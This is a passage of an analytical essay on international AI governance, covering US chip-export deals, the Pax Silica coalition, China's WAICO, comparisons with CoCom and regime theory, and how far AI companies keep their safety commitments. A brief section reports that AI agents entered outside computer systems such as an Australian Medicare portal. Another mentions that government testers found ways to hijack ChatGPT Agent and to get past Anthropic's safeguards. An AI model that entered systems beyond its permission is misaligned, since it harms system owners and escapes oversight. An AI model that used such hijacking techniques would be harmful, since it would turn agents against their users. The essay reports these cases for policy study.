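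The political scientist Victor Cha explained the choice in *Powerplay* (2016). He defines a powerplay as an unequal alliance that a strong state builds to maximize its control over a weaker one. Washington wanted to contain communism, but it also feared that its allies would drag it into a war. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, talked of marching north, and in June 1953 he released about 27,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the Korean armistice. The United States kept command of South Korea's forces and got Taiwan to agree in writing that, except in an emergency, the two governments would decide together on any use of force.

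Cha argued that this kind of control is easier one ally at a time. In a larger group, Rhee and Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan could have backed each other against Washington. Small states that want to restrain a great power therefore do better in a group.

Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein gave a different explanation in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002). They argued that American officials saw Western Europeans as members of their own community and more or less as equals, but regarded Asians as outsiders and inferiors. They thought power and strategy also mattered, but could not alone explain why the United States treated the two regions differently. They compared NATO with the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization of 1954, which had several members but a much weaker promise of common defence. The United States was therefore willing to join a group that included Asian partners, as long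 as it committed itself to less than it had in NATO.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. Cha's account suggests that Washington would bargain separately with the partners it trusts least. A modern equivalent of Rhee would be a partner that buys American chips and lets a Chinese company use them. If Hemmer and Katzenstein are right, Washington should offer fuller membership to countries it sees as similar to itself, such as Britain and Canada.

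### The technology deals

The United States had a general rule for selling advanced AI chips abroad before it replaced that rule with country-by-country negotiations. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and it sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, most countries faced limits on quantity, and China, Russia and other rivals could buy next to nothing. The rule treated countries unequally, but it set published conditions for each group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

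That same week, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained American support for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to stop American technology from reaching others, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the United States allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions. Saudi Arabia also signed its own AI partnership with the United States that month. The Gulf states need American permission for each large purchase, so the United States can reconsider further sales if it dislikes how they use the chips they already have.

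Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time, and Britain offered a welcoming market and sites for data centres. But the memorandum could take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on it over trade disputes, including British food standards and a British tax on digital services. Cooperation on technology did not end, and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration eleven months later, but the suspension showed that the United States, as the stronger party, could hold up joint research to press its demands on tax.

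Japan and South Korea signed similar technology memoranda with the United States a day apart in October 2025. The memoranda cover exports of AI systems, the protection of sensitive technology and cooperation between national testing institutes. The largest concessions are in separate trade deals, in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. Both countries have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so the partnerships have held, but this doesn't show how much of the memoranda the parties have carried out. The testing clauses also link the United States to the Japanese and South Korean institutes. A count of dedicated safety agreements leaves out these links, and including them makes the United States look more like a hub.

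Cha's account fits the Gulf deals best, since Washington wanted control over what its partners did with dangerous goods. It fits Britain less well, because nobody thought Britain was about to hand chips to China, and the United States used its leverage for commercial ends. None of these deals promises support against a third country, so they are bargains between unequal partners more than alliances in the strict sense. A clearer sign of an alliance would be a common cause among the partners, which the State Department has tried to supply.

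### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The declaration is non-binding, as AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* noted. The United States already had separate arrangements on chips and minerals with many partners. *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes these arrangements as an architecture built around an "allied" set of technologies. It treats the declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, because the declaration introduced no new policy on semiconductors.

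Pax Silica grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the Philippines among its members by June 2026. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after that month's summit. It also reported complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A separate statement on the opportunities of AI had 35 signatories at the June summit.

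The US State Department said Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted in LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica With Allies*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, spoke more bluntly at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He presented it as part of winning an AI race against opponents who use supply chains for political coercion, and said American-led systems had to become the global default. The two statements are compatible if the aim is to make partners less dependent on China without cutting China off completely. Even so, CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* identified China as the implied target, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* took the goal to be a coalition of trusted partners that could compete with China.

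Some participants use the word "alliance" themselves. The version of the founding declaration in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to Trump's call to "forge enduring economic alliances". A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website lacks that passage. Washington may have dropped it to make the text easier for later members to sign. An Israeli official, Erez Askal, called the group a "founding alliance" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

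### The San Francisco Declaration

The declaration of November 2026 is an attempt to make this loose group firmer. Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States signed it. They want to protect sensitive technology, which means software, materials and know-how as well as chips and their components, and critical infrastructure, which includes ports, power supplies and communications. According to VOA, they also say they will work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies where this could seriously endanger national security.

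*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, pointed out that the declaration on AI supply chain security signed by the United States and its partners contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. If Japan and India disagreed about whether a particular chipmaking chemical was sensitive, nothing in the declaration would settle it.

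Five working groups may fill some of these gaps. They would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of the technology itself. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the groups were still "proposed" when officials met in San Francisco and discussed what the groups might achieve in six months.

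The funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also invited bids for up to $50 million to build a system, starting in Panama, that would check cargo and make smuggling harder.

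Before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Anews, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Helberg still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* stressed that the EU had joined Pax Silica in June but had not signed the new declaration.

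They seem to have missed Helberg's date. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, still counted ten signatories the week after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. Bureaucracy Times gave the same number on 3 December, but its article was datelined 17 November and may have been out of date. The delay is modest evidence against the idea that Washington can simply command its partners.

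### Chips and models as conditions of partnership

American influence comes less from the declaration than from what partners need to buy. Rules on shipping chips leave a gap, since a Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may rent time on one in another country's data centre. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such remote access on 16 November 2026, a day after the signing, according to The Standard. Such a measure makes a partner's data centres responsible for knowing who their customers are, even if both the centre and the customer are outside the United States.

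The United States also offers inducements. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies led by American firms assemble packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign buyers. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, placed the programme alongside Pax Silica and the "somewhat erratic" American controls on chips and models. A country that buys the whole package gets good technology quickly but finds it harder to change supplier.

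In August 2026 the State Department went further, stating in a draft letter seen by Reuters that a country could not belong to both the American coalition and a rival Chinese one, according to Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026). The letter is the best single piece of evidence for the alliance view, because exclusive loyalty separates an alliance from a trade arrangement. But it was only a draft, and partners have not behaved as though they accepted it. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of working with China on AI in health care and manufacturing.

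The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 also fit the view awkwardly, because allies normally expect better treatment than the country they have allied against. The restrictions showed how much power Washington has over access, but Washington used that power against friends as well as rivals. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that withholding the best models from all foreigners undercut the administration's goal of an "enduring global alliance".

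Axios reported that month that the EU had pointed to the decision in arguing for digital sovereignty, meaning home-grown AI that no foreign government can switch off, and that Helberg called such efforts "backward and counterproductive" (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). By December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was naming the United States alongside China as a country that had restricted access to advanced technology, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The Netherlands and France were also fighting the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further limit the sale and servicing of Dutch chipmaking machines in China.

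The UAE took a different position. It already has its chips under a bilateral deal, but Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, wanted trusted partners to help shape controls so that all would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). He was describing almost exactly what small states gain from a group in Cha's account.

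Neither theory of the Asian alliances fully explains Pax Silica. Cultural closeness doesn't predict membership well, since the first signatories included Singapore and Israel, and the Gulf monarchies are in the inner group while Canada is not. A country's place in the supply chain predicts membership better. CEPA observed that most of the founders host a part of the chain that is hard to replace. Cha's account doesn't easily explain why a group exists at all, unless the group is too weak to limit American control. So far it is too weak, because Washington still decides on chip licences and access to models by itself.

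### China's rival organisation

China has built a coalition of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and the organisation started work in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. By late November it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to The Standard.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the organisation's proposed design, before its launch, with 14 other bodies and agreements on AI. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each case on whom it admits, how developed its institutions are and what it emphasises. To place the cases on a single scale, they added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO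 scored +2, the same as the BRICS statement on AI, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.

WAICO was unusual in combining an emphasis on development with membership open to any sovereign state, whatever its political system. Its stated aim is to help poorer countries get access to AI and learn to use it. Guey and colleagues see it as an example of what other scholars call competitive regime creation, in which states that dislike the existing rules build a new institution to contest them.

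The proposal also tied with two declarations as the least developed institution in the comparison. The researchers credited it with only one of the five features they looked for: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. It would probably score higher now that it has launched and is gaining members, but it is still unclear who funds it and how members make decisions.

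Beijing contrasts WAICO's open membership with American practice. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department's draft letter gives this complaint some support. But open membership doesn't make WAICO neutral. China designed it, its headquarters are in Shanghai, and a government could join mainly to please Beijing.

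Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and American and Chinese officials hold their own talks on AI safety. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that the picture of two blocs hides a good deal of agreement. His research project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and found similar priorities, such as making AI decisions open to challenge. This is a reasonable objection to talk of a new Cold War, but it has less bearing on chips and frontier models, where the dispute is over who gets them. Two countries can write identical policies on accountability while one refuses to sell chips or models to the other.

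### Pax Silica and the testing agreements compared

Judged by danger, membership and rules, as Wallander and Keohane proposed, the supply-chain group and the testing agreements come out differently.

| | Pax Silica | Testing agreements between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Theft, smuggling and economic pressure by rivals | Unknown abilities of new models, accidents and misuse |
| Who is outside | China and Russia | China and most countries without a testing institute |
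| Common rules | Shared declarations, but no list of controlled goods | Some shared methods, but no duty to accept one another's results |
| Nearest category | Alignment | Partial security management |

Pax Silica is fairly clearly an alignment. Its members worry about what other governments may do on purpose, and they exclude those governments, but its rules are too limited to make it an alliance. It would come closer to one if members agreed, for instance, to share supplies with any partner that China cut off from rare minerals.

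The testing agreements are harder to classify. A model with unexpected hacking abilities endangers every country, yet China has no part in the institutes' network. Guey and colleagues gave the network the narrowest membership score of all 15 cases and judged that it admits countries by shared values.

The network and Pax Silica also have different members. Only six of the network's ten founders signed the San Francisco Declaration. Canada has testing agreements with Britain and Australia but is outside Pax Silica. India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE signed the declaration but did not help found the network. If testing were merely a privilege of an American alliance, the two lists should match more closely.

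The American agreements with developers fit the alliance view better than the other agreements do. They serve international competition as well as safety, and in September 2026 Washington tried to test new models before the British did. Britain's renewed partnership with Canada also partly fits the view, because the two countries will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

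### Whether an alliance can contain a regime

An alliance led by the United States could still contain a regime, as NATO does. A closer parallel is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited sales of technology to communist countries from 1950 to 1994.

CoCom had no treaty and met privately in Paris. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception, but a single objection blocked it. Each member government issued its own export licences and punished offenders. CoCom had shared aims, specific rules and a procedure for exceptions, so it easily meets Krasner's definition, even though none of these had legal force.

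CoCom's members did not always obey its export rules. A Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm, Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. When the sales became public in 1987, Japan and Norway did not claim that they had been free to sell. Japan tightened its controls, partly under pressure from an angry US Congress. Levy and colleagues consider a rule still in effect when those who break it accept that it applies to them.

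CoCom also shows that partners can change a regime their leader dominates. In the 1950s its members applied tighter controls to China than to the Soviet Union because the United States insisted on it. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other allies followed, but the committee continued until 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of its work in 1996, with Russia among the founders. Its members, unlike CoCom's, can't veto one another's sales.

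Pax Silica resembles CoCom in its purpose and has more members. It has common texts, which the earlier American technology deals lacked, and the theft and smuggling provisions are the same for all ten signatories of the new declaration. But CoCom's members knew which machines were on the list and whom to ask about an exception, while a company in Singapore can't look up what the San Francisco Declaration forbids. CoCom also gave Norway the same veto as the United States. The United States still makes the important decisions in Pax Silica, and Sharaf was asking for something that CoCom's smaller members had from the start.

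The working groups could narrow the gap by producing a common list and a way to settle disagreements about it. Even then, the result would be a regime for trade in AI technology, without rules on when a developer must show a new model to foreign testers or whether one institute may warn another about what it finds. The bilateral testing agreements do not refer to Pax Silica, and would need separate common rules to become part of a regime. The proposed group on the security of superintelligence is the most likely to connect trade and testing. If it made government testing a condition for selling a model to partner countries, the testing rules would become more general, but would apply only within the alliance.

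## The view that the commitments are too weak to count

CoCom's rules stopped companies from making sales they wanted to make. Sceptics doubt that any AI agreement has had a comparable effect. They think a developer that signs a memorandum behaves much as it would have anyway, and that governments have produced many documents but no regime. Their objection could mean that common rules don't exist, or that they exist but make no difference.

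### Nonregimes and dead letters

Most research on regimes covers cases where governments managed to create one. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, objected that this makes it hard to learn what causes success, since the supposed causes may be just as common among the failures. They proposed also studying *nonregimes*, meaning cross-border policy areas with no multilateral institutions to govern what the parties do.

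A nonregime is worth studying only if the parties could all gain from cooperation and at least one other condition favours it, such as pressure from campaigners or support from the world's leading power. Nobody is puzzled, for example, that states have no treaty on street litter. For their own research, Dimitrov and colleagues defined nonregimes more narrowly, as the absence of a binding treaty. Some nonregimes exist because nobody has seriously tried to negotiate, as with coral reefs, and others because talks stall, as with forests.

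Dimitrov and colleagues count even an ineffective regime as a regime, so a dead-letter regime, whose rules exist only on paper, is not a nonregime. To fix a dead-letter regime, governments need to start following the rules they have, but in a nonregime they must first agree on some.

Several of the cases resemble the AI agreements. In competition policy, 84 authorities belonged to a network that published recommendations on how companies should notify governments of mergers. Dimitrov and colleagues called the network the most successful multilateral cooperation on the subject so far, but classed competition policy as a nonregime because the recommendations were not binding. The network of AI safety institutes works similarly but has fewer members.

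The companies' pledges are closer to the 1991 pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range than strategic ones. President George H.W. Bush announced American cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev followed with Soviet cuts. Neither side declared how many weapons it had, let the other check, or accepted a legal duty to keep its word. Each AI developer also announces its own limits, and a rival or a foreign government usually can't confirm that it keeps to them.

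The hardest case to classify is Safe Harbor, a bilateral agreement on transfers of personal data that the United States and the European Union reached in 2000. Many American businesses failed to comply, and neither side did much to enforce it. Dimitrov and colleagues called it "tantamount to a nonregime", which is hard to reconcile with their view that ineffective regimes still count as regimes. They may have meant that a bilateral agreement with so little compliance and enforcement never became a regime. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015.

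AI as a whole is not a nonregime even on the strict definition, because the Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI and human rights. The testing of frontier models does qualify, because it has no treaty even though nearly every country would gain from early warning of a dangerous ability and 22 leaders have asked for mandatory tests. But the same definition would not count CoCom as a regime, although it plainly affected trade without a treaty. Krasner's definition doesn't require a treaty, so a sceptic who wants to make more than a point about words has to show that the promises have little effect on conduct.

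### Critics of AI governance

Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, wrote *The AI Governance Arms Race* before most of the bilateral agreements existed. She thought the mixture of summits, declarations and pledges often looked more like "governance spectacle" than progress. Without enforcement, she argued, companies can pick the guidelines that suit them. She accepted that voluntary commitments are useful in a technology's early years, but wanted summits to lead to binding agreements.

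Csernatoni also worried that symbolic measures hide the need for real ones. If she is right, a weak promise can be worse than none, because it lets a government tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. Forest policy offers a precedent. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the governments that set up the United Nations Forum on Forests deliberately gave it no power to make policy. The United States wanted to present the forum as a success so that a treaty would seem unnecessary. Canada, France and other supporters of a treaty also wanted a powerless forum, to show that only a treaty would be enough.

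Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the weakness of AI governance to the interests of the two leading powers. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from letting other countries constrain them. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chatham House expects that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

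Limited funding makes the problem worse. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators can't afford to examine frontier models independently, so they rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers choose to give. The British and American institutes have skilled testers, so this applies less to them than to almost all others, but even they have no general power to require developers to hand over a model.

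Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint about the Paris Call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that such statements never work without regulators to follow up.

None of these critics uses the word "nonregime" or examines the bilateral agreements one by one. They explain why a company could safely ignore its promises, but they don't show that companies do so.

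### Studies of what companies have done

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 16 companies, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

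The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, had the lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent according to the abstract but 22.9 per cent according to the results section. The paper also reports that eleven companies scored zero on this and none got full marks, which is consistent only with the lower figure.

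One question was whether a company had shared non-public safety information with the American government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, because of their memoranda with the US institute. In this case, the bilateral agreements gave some substance to a general promise that the other 14 companies had also made.

A company can score low and still have kept its word, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A developer that guards its model weights well but does not disclose how would score zero. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label.

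One of the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the 16 original signatories had fallen short. The list of signatories later grew to 20, and 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

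Governments showed little interest in holding companies to the promise when it came due. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet observed in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies. The G7 has shown similarly little interest in its own Hiroshima code. It updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

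Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do. They work at SaferAI, a research group that Campos also belongs to. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

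Much of the shortfall comes from vague wording. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Hardly any company commits to looking for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet. A company could raise its score to 54 per cent by copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion.

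Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and they admit that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The larger limitation is that they assessed only texts, so a company could score well without following its own framework. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and safety tests.

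The most recent assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers conduct as well as texts. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and no company got more than a D+ for preventing existential risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several reviewers share its worries. Mistral, which got an F, complained that the index penalises companies that release open models. The grades also measure safety in general, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still do badly.

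Together, the studies support the claim that the promises are vague and that companies keep them unevenly. They don't show how the companies would have behaved without the promises.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April a Google manager said the model had no model card because the release was experimental, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most powerful AI. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had also not said whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model.

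In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The legislators said the model card that eventually appeared was minimal and lacked real detail about outside evaluations. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

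Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked the model. But the company told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it to the public.

The wording of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) supports Google's defence. Companies should be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", but the text sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not oblige an American company to show a model to the British before release. Google's defence is weaker when judged by the purpose of the promise, because a later report could not help people who were already using the model in March decide whether to start. The promise has very little content if a company can postpone transparency by calling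 a public release experimental.

The affair is still some of the best evidence that the Seoul commitments have some force. The critics appealed to the text, and Google claimed to have followed it, when it could have replied that a voluntary pledge didn't concern anyone else. Those are two of the three signs that Levy and colleagues look for. The evidence would be stronger if the complaint had come from the British government, which had helped to obtain the pledge, but ministers don't seem to have accused Google of anything in public.

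### Anthropic's promise to pause

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

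By July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies, so it doesn't rest on the reviewers' general opinion of the companies.

There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the public faces much the same danger and the company loses its influence. But the condition works badly when everyone adopts it. If two companies are level and each promises to stop only if it is well ahead, neither has to stop, however dangerous the models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

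It is unclear whether Anthropic's change broke the Seoul commitments. The commitments include a promise to stop, with no exception for a close race, but a company that sets its own threshold could avoid a breach by moving it. A threshold would do little to limit a company that moved it whenever a rival caught up.

No government or fellow signatory seems to have publicly treated the change as a breach. Officials may have complained privately, or concluded that Anthropic had stayed within the text. Some other signatories could hardly object, since they were weakening their own pledges. Whatever the reason, the episode weakens the case for a regime more than the Gemini dispute does. The pledge to stop was the most demanding part of the commitments, and when competition made it hard to keep, several companies changed it without having to answer to the governments that had welcomed it. Testing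 by the institutes continued, so the episode is stronger evidence against the rule on pausing than against the norm that outsiders should examine models.

### Warnings after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents run by AI companies entered computer systems outside those companies, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A shared rule on warnings would be most valuable in a case like this, because the affected country may have no other relationship with the developer.

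The published terms of Australia's memorandum with Anthropic don't appear to include a duty to report incidents or a deadline for doing so. Australia had no known memorandum with the other four big American developers. Judging by the public texts, whether a company warned the Australian government depended on Australian law or the company's own judgement. A notice under ordinary privacy or computer-crime law would be useful to Australia, but it would not be evidence of an AI regime.

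The Hiroshima code calls for developers to share information about incidents, but it sets no time limit. Companies have disclosed several incidents, but they have other reasons to do so, such as the fear that a journalist will report them first. Singapore and Anthropic gave different answers on how quickly a company should warn governments, which suggests that expectations had not yet settled. The signatories of the Paris Call promised early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" only in November, after these events.

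An agreement would clearly have succeeded if it led a developer to tell a foreign government about an incident early, despite some disadvantage to the developer. No such case seems to be public.

### What high compliance can and can't show

Political scientists have argued for decades about what it means when parties keep or break their agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states mostly keep them. Governments negotiate agreements that suit their interests, and following a settled rule saves them from weighing the pros and cons each time. When states lapse, the cause is often innocent, such as vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a whole economy. They thought the remedy is usually to clarify the rule, help the struggling party and make everyone's conduct more visible, and that punishment is rarely needed.

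Some AI commitments fit this account. Google and its critics disagreed partly because the Seoul text doesn't specify when a company has to be transparent. Wang and colleagues found that several White House commitments, such as the one to protect children, were so broad that a company could hardly know how to meet them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may show only that an agreement asked for little. They judge an agreement by its *depth*, which is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Parties that promise only what they would have done anyway can comply perfectly with an agreement that has no depth.

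Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because they make cheating more profitable. If waiting for a government test delays a launch by a day, almost any developer will wait. If it delays the launch by three months while a rival takes the customers, the developer will wait only if breaking the promise would hurt it more than waiting. Downs and his colleagues therefore expected deep agreements to need enforcement, and they warned against drawing lessons about them from shallow ones.

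The White House commitments include a clear example of a promise that companies would have kept anyway. All 16 companies promised to report what their models can do, and all of them did. Wang and colleagues noted that market forces clearly encourage this, since companies have to tell people what a model is good for in order to sell it. The table compares this promise with more demanding ones. Its last column is a rough judgement and doesn't come from the studies.

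| Promise | Record | Likely cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | All 16 White House signatories | None, since it helps sales |
| Join a forum for sharing information | All 16 White House signatories | Low |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories | Moderate, since critics can quote it |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | Evidence for 2 of 16 White House signatories | Moderate, since testers may find serious flaws |
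| Pause if the danger is too great | Four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges | Very high |

Compliance is highest for the promises that are easiest to keep, roughly as Downs and his colleagues would predict. This pattern is suggestive at most, because the rows cover different companies and the low figure for sharing information may partly reflect a lack of published evidence.

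An older case suggests that companies will keep expensive promises when violations are easy to detect and punish. From the 1950s, a treaty limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but crews often ignored it because nobody was there to see. Later rules required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, yet Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that almost all owners installed them. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and governments could stop ships without them from trading.

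Access to models is like the tanks in that breaches are easy to detect, since an institute always knows whether it has received a model. Breaches of companies' internal thresholds are harder to detect, like discharges in the open sea. But detection was only part of why the tanker rule worked. The UK institute knows when a developer has refused it access, and it still can't keep the model off the market.

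### Fixes and new laws

Defenders of the agreements reply that testing has already made models safer, and in at least some cases it has. OpenAI (2025), in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, described two flaws that the American institute found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it had restructured its safeguards because of one technique the testers found for getting past them.

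Both accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in making the partnerships look good. Still, they describe specific faults and repairs, so they are better evidence than a general statement that testing is going well. A sceptic can answer that any software company wants to fix its security flaws, which makes this cooperation shallow in Downs and his colleagues' sense. That is fair, but a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and the agreements gave skilled outsiders the access they needed to find such flaws. The agreements changed what the companies knew, which Keohane saw as one of a regime's main uses. No one has yet shown that they make a company do something it didn't want to do, such as delay a profitable launch.

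Defenders also argue that soft commitments can prepare the way for law. People who spoke to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* valued the voluntary pledges partly for letting officials see prototypes of possible policies. Soft commitments have become law in other fields. In the late 1980s, United Nations bodies set up a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of dangerous chemicals, and in 1998 governments turned it into the binding Rotterdam Convention.

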